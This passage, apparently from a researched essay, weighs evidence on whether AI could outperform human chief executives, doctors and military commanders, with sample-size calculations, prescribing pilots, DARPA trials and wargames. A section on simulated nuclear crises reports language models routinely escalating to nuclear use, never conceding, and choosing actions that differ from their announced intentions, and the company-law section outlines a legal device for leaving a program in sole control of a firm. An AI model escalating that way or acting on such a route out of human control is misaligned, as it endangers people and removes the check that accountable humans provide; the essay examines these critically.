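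Management researchers have worked on the human version of this problem since the 1970s. They take many companies' results over many years and divide the variation among the industry, the year, the company and the chief executive. The usual difficulty is that each chief executive holds the job for only a few years. If every chief executive served five years and results were pure luck, their five-year averages would still differ, just as some people average higher than others over five throws of a die. A simple calculation would then attribute about a fifth of the variation to the chief executives. With ten-year terms, this false share would be about a tenth.

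Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that the effects of CEOs on company performance found in earlier studies were hardly larger than chance would produce. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that a better statistical method put the effect well above chance. They may well be right, but experts have disagreed about this even with decades of data on thousands of CEOs, so a few years of results from one AI will not settle whether it manages a company better than a person would.

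A neater study, published by Morten Bennedsen and colleagues in 2020, used Danish hospital records to track how companies did while their chief executives were ill in hospital. Profitability fell, and it didn't fall in the same way when other senior managers were ill. This is good evidence that chief executives matter. But the study compares having a chief executive at work with having one in hospital, so it doesn't show how much a company would gain by replacing a competent one with a better one, which is what an AI would have to be.

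A rough calculation shows how much data such a comparison needs. Say that a company's yearly return typically varies by 30 percentage points for reasons unrelated to management, and that a better manager adds 3 points a year. Averaging over *n* firm-years reduces the noise to 30/√*n*, the standard error. By a common convention, a difference counts as real when it is at least two standard errors from zero, so 3 must be at least 2 × 30/√*n*. Solving for *n* gives:

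*n* = (2 × 30/3)² = 400 firm-years

An AI chief executive would have to run one company for 400 years, or a hundred companies for four years each. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that researchers already know exactly what human managers would have achieved. If they have to measure that too, they need 800 firm-years for AI managers and another 800 for human managers. A recession also hits many companies at once, so a hundred companies observed over the same four years provide less evidence than the formula implies.

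The number of firm-years needed drops quickly if the machine is much better. An advantage of 30 points a year would take only four firm-years to detect, and the public could see it without statistics. But an AI only somewhat better than the best human chief executives could run large companies for years, making shareholders richer, without anyone being able to prove it was better.

A retail chain could run a better test. It could choose shops at random, give half of them AI managers and the other half experienced human managers, and compare their profits after a year. Shops in one chain sell the same goods under the same brand, so their results should vary less. If the variation were 10 points instead of 30, about 90 shops in each group would be enough to detect a 3-point advantage. The experiment would test shop managers but not chief executives, because a chain has only one chief executive,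 whose decisions affect both groups alike.

### Human directors and liability

Company law is also an obstacle to putting a machine at the head of a company. In Britain, every company must have at least one human director. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be human, and Germany requires the same of everyone on a company's management board. A board can delegate much of everyday management to software, but its members still have to supervise the business and can't hand over their own responsibilities.

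The obvious way round this is to appoint a human director who signs whatever the machine proposes. British law forbids this by requiring directors to exercise independent judgement, but a court would rarely learn of it unless the company failed or someone sued. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has proposed a more ingenious method that uses the limited liability company, a flexible form of business whose owners can write most of its rules. A person sets up such a company, writes into its operating agreement that it must act as a given program directs, and then withdraws as its only member. The company can still own property and make contracts, but a program controls it and no human owns it. Critics reply that many states dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, and that courts and legislatures would be unlikely to tolerate the trick for long. In 2017 the European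 Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day have legal status as "electronic persons", but the idea met strong opposition and never became law.

Smaller obstacles affect an AI manager sooner. Swedish businesses often ask for BankID, a digital proof of identity that only a person can hold, and Mona couldn't get one. According to Vedomosti, it signed a three-year fixed-price contract with the energy company Vattenfall instead of looking for the cheapest electricity. A human café owner with the same judgement would have had more suppliers to choose from, so part of Mona's bill reflects its legal position rather than its ability.

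Someone also has to be legally responsible for the machine's mistakes. A program has no money to pay damages and can't go to prison, so the company that uses it is liable, and sometimes so are directors who failed to supervise it. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was responsible for the wrong advice it gave a passenger about fares. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. Andon Labs accepts responsibility from the start by employing Luna's staff itself, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

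Directors who carry that liability will want the power to overrule the machine, and as long as they have that power, sceptics can credit them with the company's success. A board that wanted the machine to get the credit could publish every decision the machine proposed and show which ones people changed.

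## A hospital run by AI

No AI runs a hospital. Running one would mean diagnosing patients, deciding how to treat them, and managing beds, staff and emergencies day and night. AI is furthest along in diagnosis, where it has beaten doctors on difficult written cases. In treatment, programs in one American state have begun to renew prescriptions and choose acne creams under doctors' supervision. In management, AI mostly makes forecasts and raises alarms.

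### Difficult cases on paper

Microsoft reported the widest margin over doctors in 2025. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark built from 304 cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published as teaching puzzles. A program or a physician starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies the answers, and makes up a plausible result if a test isn't in the file. Another model accepts the diagnosis only if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the published one.

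Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of the most likely diseases, another argues against the leading theory, and a third resists expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected an antibiotic, ordered brain scans and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

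| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO at its most accurate | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases, but the AI systems did at least as well on those as on the full set. The restrictions on the physicians matter more than the difference in cases. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information, because they might have found the published answers, and they could not consult colleagues. All 21 were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

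Even the best physician solved only 41 per cent of the cases, so MAI-DxO would probably still have beaten these doctors without the restrictions. But the experiment compared it with generalists working from memory. Nori and colleagues ask whether the fairer comparison is with an individual physician or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists. The claim that a machine could replace a hospital requires a comparison with the whole team, which they didn't test.

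The benchmark also has no healthy patients, so it can't measure false alarms. Suppose one patient in a hundred at an ordinary clinic has a serious disease, and a system wrongly suspects it in one in twenty of the others. The system would raise about five false alarms for every real case, and each could lead to a needless biopsy.

### Diagnosis in real clinics

Google has tried its diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, on real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 100 patients of a Boston clinic told AMIE their symptoms up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched every conversation on a shared screen, ready to stop it if it met written criteria, such as a risk of self-harm, but never had to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 per cent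 of cases. Evaluators who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the doctors', although the doctors' plans were more practical and cost less.

It is hard to tell from this how AMIE compares with a doctor working alone, because the doctors received its transcript and list of diagnoses before seeing the patient. The list may have improved their diagnoses. It may also have made AMIE look more accurate by influencing the final diagnosis, which the researchers took from the patient's records eight weeks later. On the other hand, AMIE had only the patients' typed answers, while doctors who met patients in person could examine them. The clinic had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

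Much stronger evidence comes from MASAI, a large randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. In the trial, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

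*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Its main measure was interval cancers, which screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Among 105,934 women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it (HealthDay, 2026). Earlier analyses of the trial found that screening with AI detected 29 per cent more cancers and reduced radiologists' workload by 44 per cent, with no increase in false positives (The ASCO Post).

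The trial's conclusion was that AI-supported screening was "non-inferior", or no worse by more than a margin set in advance, though some headlines said that AI had cut interval cancers by 12 per cent. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The standard error of the difference between two such counts is about √(82 + 93), or 13, so chance could easily produce a gap of 11. The trial also didn't test whether fewer women died. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the result shows that one radiologist with AI can usually replace two, which is valuable, but it doesn't show that AI can replace both.

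Regulators have allowed a few programs to diagnose without a doctor. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. No specialist has to interpret the image. But the program looks for only one disease, and its authorisation did not persuade the public that machines had overtaken doctors.

Patients can also consult a chatbot without a doctor. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this by giving 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asking what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full scenario, the language models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so in about a third of cases at most, no better than people who used a search engine or their other usual sources. Users often left out important symptoms,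 and they didn't always pick the right suggestion from the several a model offered. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, a high score on written cases doesn't guarantee that a patient at home will get the right answer.

### Advice on treatment

The largest study of AI advice in everyday care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult. The tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must read a red warning before continuing, but still makes every decision.

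Independent physicians later reviewed the notes and found that clinicians who had the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool, as the share of visits in which their first entries drew a red warning fell from 45 to 35 per cent over the study.

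It is less clear whether patients got better. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinicians had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit such a clinic recover anyway, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But the reviewers judged written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement they found may be in the records rather than the care. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which had an interest in the outcome. Most clinicians at Penda are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. AI might help a senior hospital doctor less.

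### Utah lets AI prescribe

AI Consult is decision support, like most AI in medicine, but Utah has gone further. State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The first pilot began in December 2025 with a start-up called Doctronic. For $4, its AI checks a patient's prescription history, asks some medical questions and decides whether to renew a prescription for one of about 190 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes to treatment. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* that the AI would work "without physician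 involvement", but about three months into the pilot the state said a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal. This was still the case after seven months. "Right now it's still humans in the loop," Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, but he added that the AI was "still doing all the work".

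Results for the first five months, which came from Doctronic's own physicians, are mixed. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It refused renewal in the other 28 per cent, and the physicians agreed with 69 per cent of the refusals they reviewed on clinical grounds. If those refusals were typical, overall agreement was about 85 per cent (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69). Doctronic had previously told regulators that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases.

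The company also reports that either a first or a second physician found 97 per cent of the recommended renewals appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the cases that the first hadn't approved, so the extra review could raise the figure but not lower it. A more basic problem is that agreement with doctors can't show that a machine is better than they are. If the AI noticed a dangerous interaction that the physician had missed, the disagreement would count against the AI. Someone would have to track what happened to the patients to find out which of them was right.

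In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which it said it had learned about only after it was live. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the AI office also considered whether the pilot should require access to the health records held by a patient's regular doctor. The office said on its website that no one had reported a serious safety incident, but that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

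On 5 October, Nolla Health began a bolder pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history, and the AI chooses among eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla met the licensing board beforehand, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the company must report any harm to a patient within 24 hours. In both pilots, the companies plan to reduce human supervision in stages.

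| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla Health, acne |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A practitioner authorises every renewal | A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out |
| 2 | The company checks 10% of decisions | The AI prescribes for 400 more patients, and a physician reviews the prescriptions weekly |
| 3 | The company checks a random sample | A physician checks at least 10% each month |

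Utah approved two more pilots at the same time, one for refills and one for pelvic floor exercises. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the state also has agreements with two large health systems for future pilots. This is still far from letting AI treat someone with sepsis or chest pain. But a company that wants to reduce supervision now has a procedure to follow, which is true of few other candidates for a singularity moment.

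### Who is responsible for a mistake

A doctor who uses AI as an adviser normally remains responsible for the patient, and may be liable for malpractice after accepting bad advice that a competent doctor would have questioned. Rejecting good advice is also a legal risk in principle, but following usual practice is a familiar defence. Doctors therefore have a reason to be cautious about unusual suggestions, even correct ones, and that caution would deprive patients of some of the benefits of a superior system.

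According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state has agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. The regulator's promise shouldn't by itself prevent an injured patient from suing. Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. Insurance solves only part of the problem, because a program has no licence to lose and the same fault could harm many patients before anyone noticed it.

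Each prescription from Nolla carries a clinician's name, although Nolla's chief executive says that no person writes them. The name may satisfy a pharmacy, but it makes it harder to tell who made the decisions. Anyone who later looked at the prescriptions would attribute them to the clinician, who would appear to deserve the credit if the patients did unusually well.

### Beds, staffing and emergencies

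The phrase "AI hospital" became popular in 2024, when researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing published Agent Hospital, a simulation in which language models play the doctors, nurses and patients. The doctor agents improve by treating thousands of simulated patients and keeping a record of what worked. After treating about ten thousand, one doctor agent scored 93 per cent on examination questions about respiratory diseases.

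The patients were all simulated, though some newspapers called this the world's first AI hospital. The software assigns their diseases, so the correct diagnosis is known from the start, and no patient forgets to mention a symptom or deteriorates for reasons the model doesn't cover. Tsinghua later launched a real project under a similar name to bring such systems into medical practice, but the published scores come from the simulation.

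Real hospitals use AI for narrower tasks. Since 2016 staff at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore have used a command centre with forecasting software to decide where to put incoming patients. Other programs draft rotas or predict how many people will arrive at the emergency department. Managers still decide which operations to cancel when beds run out. Scheduling too few staff, as the AI shop manager Luna did at weekends, could kill someone on an intensive care ward.

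Hospitals have more evidence about alarms that warn staff when a patient is getting worse. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two thirds of cases, even though it raised alarms for 18 per cent of all hospital patients. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, had better results with its own program, in which specially trained nurses monitored the alarms remotely and called the ward when necessary. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues reported in 2020 that patients were about 16 per cent less likely to die within 30 days of an alarm than similar patients at hospitals where the system wasn't yet running. Both programs are older than today's language models, but the contrast suggests that an alarm's usefulness depends heavily on who receives it and what they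 do next.

### A trial that could settle the question

None of these studies shows that AI can treat hospital patients better than good doctors can, but a randomised trial could. The organisers would pick a common and dangerous condition, such as pneumonia, and hospitals that already treat it well. They would randomly assign consenting patients to doctors working alone, to doctors with AI advice, or to an AI that chooses the tests, drugs and date of discharge while staff carry out its instructions. The AI in charge would need to outperform doctors with AI advice as well as doctors alone, because many hospitals will soon have doctors working with AI advice.

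The main outcomes would be deaths within 30 days and serious complications, assessed by people who don't know which group each patient was in. The organisers should adjust both for risk. A statistical model uses each patient's age, other illnesses and test results on arrival to estimate their chance of dying, and the analysts compare actual deaths with the number expected. A hospital with 40 deaths and 50 expected has done better than one with 20 deaths and 15 expected. Random allocation makes the groups similar on average, so the adjustment matters less here than in a comparison of hospitals, but it still corrects for chance imbalances.

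The trial would also need a human fallback, with written rules for when a doctor takes over from the AI. AMIE's supervisors had such rules. In a hospital, the triggers might include a sudden fall in blood pressure, an order above the maximum dose or a request from the patient. Ethics committees would be unlikely to approve the trial without a fallback, but having one makes it harder to credit the machine with the results, because doctors who took over the sickest 5 per cent of the AI's patients might prevent most of the deaths in its group.

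The organisers should therefore count each patient in the group they started in, so that the AI can't improve its record by handing the hardest cases to doctors. They should also publish every case in which doctors took over, and the reason. If doctors rarely took over, and mostly for patients who turned out to be in no danger, sceptics would struggle to credit the doctors with the result.

Such a trial would be large but feasible. Suppose that 5 per cent of patients die under doctors' care and that the AI could reduce this to 4.5 per cent. By the usual standards, which accept a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and require an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of patients needed in each group is:

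*n* = 7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.045 × 0.955) / 0.005² ≈ 28,400

Three groups of that size would total about 85,000 patients, fewer than MASAI enrolled. If the AI reduced deaths to 4 per cent, about 6,700 patients in each group would be enough.

Few other fields could run this test. Hospitals treat many thousands of people with the same condition every year, the results are known within weeks, and nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better. Medicine also has ethics committees and a long tradition of assigning treatments at random. A company has only one chief executive at a time, and by the last section's rough calculation, a comparison would need 800 firm-years of results on each side. There are even fewer wars to compare, and none can be fought again under a different commander.

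Medicine has much less of this advantage when a trial compares hospital managers. The organisers would have to assign whole hospitals to AI or human managers, and patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes because they share staff, equipment and a local population. If differences between hospitals account for 1 per cent of the variation in deaths and each hospital contributes 1,000 patients, the trial needs about 11 times as many patients as before (1 + 999 × 0.01), or more than 300 hospitals in each group. Trials could therefore show that AI is better than doctors at treating patients long before they could show whether it is better than human managers at running a hospital.

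### Would patients accept the proof?

Even a clear result might not persuade patients to do without a doctor. In an American poll in March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults whether they would rely on information from AI, a human or both for "reading medical scans" if it "were proven that an AI tool is more accurate than a human". *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 81 per cent chose both, 14 per cent the human alone and 3 per cent the AI alone.

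Press reports described the finding too broadly. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reported that 81 per cent would still want a human doctor involved in their care even if an AI system had proved more reliable. Quinnipiac asked only about reading scans, and people might answer differently about surgery or being told they have cancer.

The poll's organisers attribute the answers to a lack of trust. That is probably part of the explanation, since Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) also found only 42 per cent of Americans open to AI in their care, down from 52 per cent in 2024. But the question doesn't specify that the AI alone is more accurate than an AI and a human together. A respondent could accept the proof and still expect a radiologist to catch some of the machine's mistakes. A combination of this kind worked well in the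 MASAI trial.

A second opinion doesn't always help, however. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave written cases to 50 physicians, half of whom could use GPT-4. The physicians with access did hardly better than those without it, while GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than those without it. Some physicians with access had apparently kept to their own diagnosis when GPT-4 had a better one. If that happened in hospitals, some patients would die because a human made the final decision, and people who chose a doctor assisted by AI over AI alone would have chosen the less accurate option without knowing it.

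People may also be more willing to use AI than they tell pollsters. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 20 per cent said they had used AI tools for medical advice, and Pavelle says many Utah patients come back almost immediately to renew a second prescription. Those patients are choosing convenience for a routine task, usually with a doctor still checking, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would choose for a serious illness. A better test of acceptance would be to tell people that the AI alone makes fewer fatal mistakes than the AI and a doctor together, then ask them to choose again.

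## AI in military command

No country has publicly put an AI system in command of its forces. Whether one could outdo a general depends on which military job it would take over. A pilot flies one aircraft, while a planner works out how to carry out an operation, such as an airstrike, with the forces available. A campaign commander decides what the fighting should achieve, which risks to accept and when to stop. AI has beaten a fighter pilot in a simulator and outscored officers on one step of planning, but it has commanded campaigns only in games.

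### Flying a fighter

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest between programs flying simulated F-16 fighters in dogfights, or close-range combat. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that a program from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, defeated programs from seven other companies and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot, "Banger", had recently graduated from the F-16 weapons instructor course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

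Aviation Today (2020) reported that a weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event called the program's aiming "superhuman" but warned that it had perfect information about both aircraft, an advantage that never exists in a real fight. Reckless passes in the simulator also endangered no one, and Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that nobody had yet trained the simulated pilots to follow safety guidelines.

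DARPA then moved to real aircraft. In 2023 AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) called this the first test of its kind in the air. The teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The Pentagon announced no winner, and DefenseScoop was still waiting for details when it published its article. The flights are therefore good evidence that AI can fly safely near another aircraft at high speed, but no evidence that it fights better than a person.

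### Planning an operation

Since 2025 the US Air Force has compared plans made by AI with plans made by people in a series of experiments called DASH. Software teams build a planning tool in about two weeks, and battle managers then work on simulated problems with and without it. In the first experiment, the Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

The second was about choosing the best weapon for each target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes a general on the project as saying that the AI tools were some 400 times faster, but that not all of their plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and an expert would have to look closely to find them. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed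 and accuracy*, says the software was about as accurate as people. The two accounts can both be true, because people make mistakes too. Henley adds that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent.

The third experiment, in September 2025, produced the main result. American, Canadian and British operators and seven software teams received problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled ship. The table compares their results, reported in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, with those of the second experiment.

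| Experiment | People | AI tools | Plans judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | About the same share for both |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | People 48%, best tool 97% |

The Air Force judged the plans itself and had a stake in its own programme's success. It also reported only the best score among seven tools, which probably overstates that tool's ability, though luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 points. Henley doesn't say how many plans the percentages cover.

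A bigger problem is that the organisers deliberately made the test hard for people. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that they gave the operators unfamiliar work and put them under time pressure. Most knew air operations but had to plan for sea, space and cyberspace as well. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified approximations of their usual data, after reading about 20 pages of new material that they often forgot or misremembered. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. The company with the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could process them.

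If professional planners get fewer than half their plans right, the problems were probably far from their normal work. A fairer comparison would give experienced staff familiar problems and have outside judges score the plans without knowing who or what wrote them. AI might still do better in a real war, which also brings unfamiliar problems and too little time. But producing options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

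The experiments of 2026 combined several steps. In May, tools from different companies identified what was happening, matched forces to it and proposed plans. One air battle manager said his team could finish five or six tasks in the time one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Analysis of the data was still under way, so this is one user's impression. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's official account of a later experiment, gives no figures comparing people with machines. It quotes Ohlund as saying that the Air Force wants to move on to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would be closer to what commanders face.

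### Command in games

The board game Diplomacy has some of that ambiguity. Seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War, negotiate in private and reveal their moves at the same time, so success depends on persuading rivals and judging whom to trust. In 2022 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta published results for CICERO, a program that combined a language model with strategic planning. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. That was impressive against ordinary online players, but CICERO didn't face the game's champions in the study.

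Chinese researchers had tested programs in wargames earlier. In September 2017 a program called Prophet 1.0 beat human teams 7–1 with no human help, and in December it beat top teams 3–1, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting*. If the sides had been evenly matched, a program would win at least seven of eight games about 3.5 per cent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the first result. But how much a win shows about command in war depends on how closely the game's rules resemble war, and a program can exploit a flaw in the rules that wouldn't exist in a real one.

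Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* describes a more recent project, a "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University in Shijiazhuang. It had supreme authority over its side in large computer wargames involving every branch of the armed forces. The researchers designed it to resemble a human commander in experience, personality and even flaws. That makes it useful for training officers, but it isn't an attempt to surpass human generals. Chen reports no wins against human commanders, and the scientists confined the system to a laboratory because Chinese rules forbid AI to lead the armed forces.

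### Simulated nuclear crises

Winning is an ambiguous measure when the players have nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

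Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options, described in words, that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to imitate an accident, and only the side whose action was changed learned that it was unintended.

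At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear move that an accident escalated to all-out war. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

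GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models and won six of the eight with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, the chance of all six wins falling among those eight games would be 28/924, or about 3 per cent. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also involved different crises, so the time limit may not fully explain the difference. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have badly misjudged how far it would escalate.

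The game's rules weaken the more alarming results. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, and a large enough lead won the game, so conceding was close to choosing defeat. Mutual destruction required both sides to choose all-out war in the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. The models may have learned that this game rewarded aggression without being aggressive in general.

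Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and stresses that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. No people played, so the study can't show whether the models did better or worse than human leaders. By Payne's account, Max Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the models' choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed. Earlier that year, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simpler scenarios. All these models are now out of date, but the three studies, which had different designs, all suggest that language models lean towards escalation.

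John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev are remembered well for the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 because both made concessions and nobody used a nuclear weapon. Both would have scored poorly in Payne's game.

### AI in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven, which Palantir developed, combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders identify and prioritise targets. This is decision support, though on a larger scale than in any earlier war.

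Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* reports that his spokesman told Bloomberg such tools help soldiers make smarter decisions faster, and adds that humans still pulled the trigger.

Accounts of what the AI contributed rest largely on unnamed sources. Two of them told The Washington Post that Maven, working with Anthropic's Claude, had proposed hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. According to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), the Pentagon did not immediately respond to the newspaper, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump had barred government agencies from using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute over mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The agencies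 had six months to remove it, so the military kept using it.

The gravest allegation concerns a strike that hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day. Iranian state media first gave the death toll as 165, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, while O'Connor puts it at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were involved, and the reported causes are outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by late November, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

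| Claim about the war | Basis |
|---|---|
| US forces used AI tools | Named American officers |
| Maven and Claude proposed and ranked targets | Unnamed sources |
| AI contributed to the Minab strike | Press reports, with the official findings unpublished |
| AI set the aims of the campaign | No report claims this |

The speed of the first day raises doubts about whether human approval was a meaningful check. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes for each, and planners had prepared some targets before the war, so the average alone doesn't prove that people approved targets without properly reviewing them. But Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review each target is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

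Nearly nine months after the attack, the United States had not won. Iran was still striking American forces in the region, and the danger kept most tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz. In July Cooper reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. Feldstein argues that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory, which the targeting systems don't assess. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely performed as programmed. If so, AI succeeded at planning in this war and the human commanders failed.

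Evidence on civilian harm is also thin. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed early American use of AI for targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Shabibi also reports that harm rose when the technology was introduced. That is a warning, but it doesn't show that AI caused the rise, because the number of strikes, their targets and the rules for approving them could also have changed at the same time.

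### Why a victory would prove little

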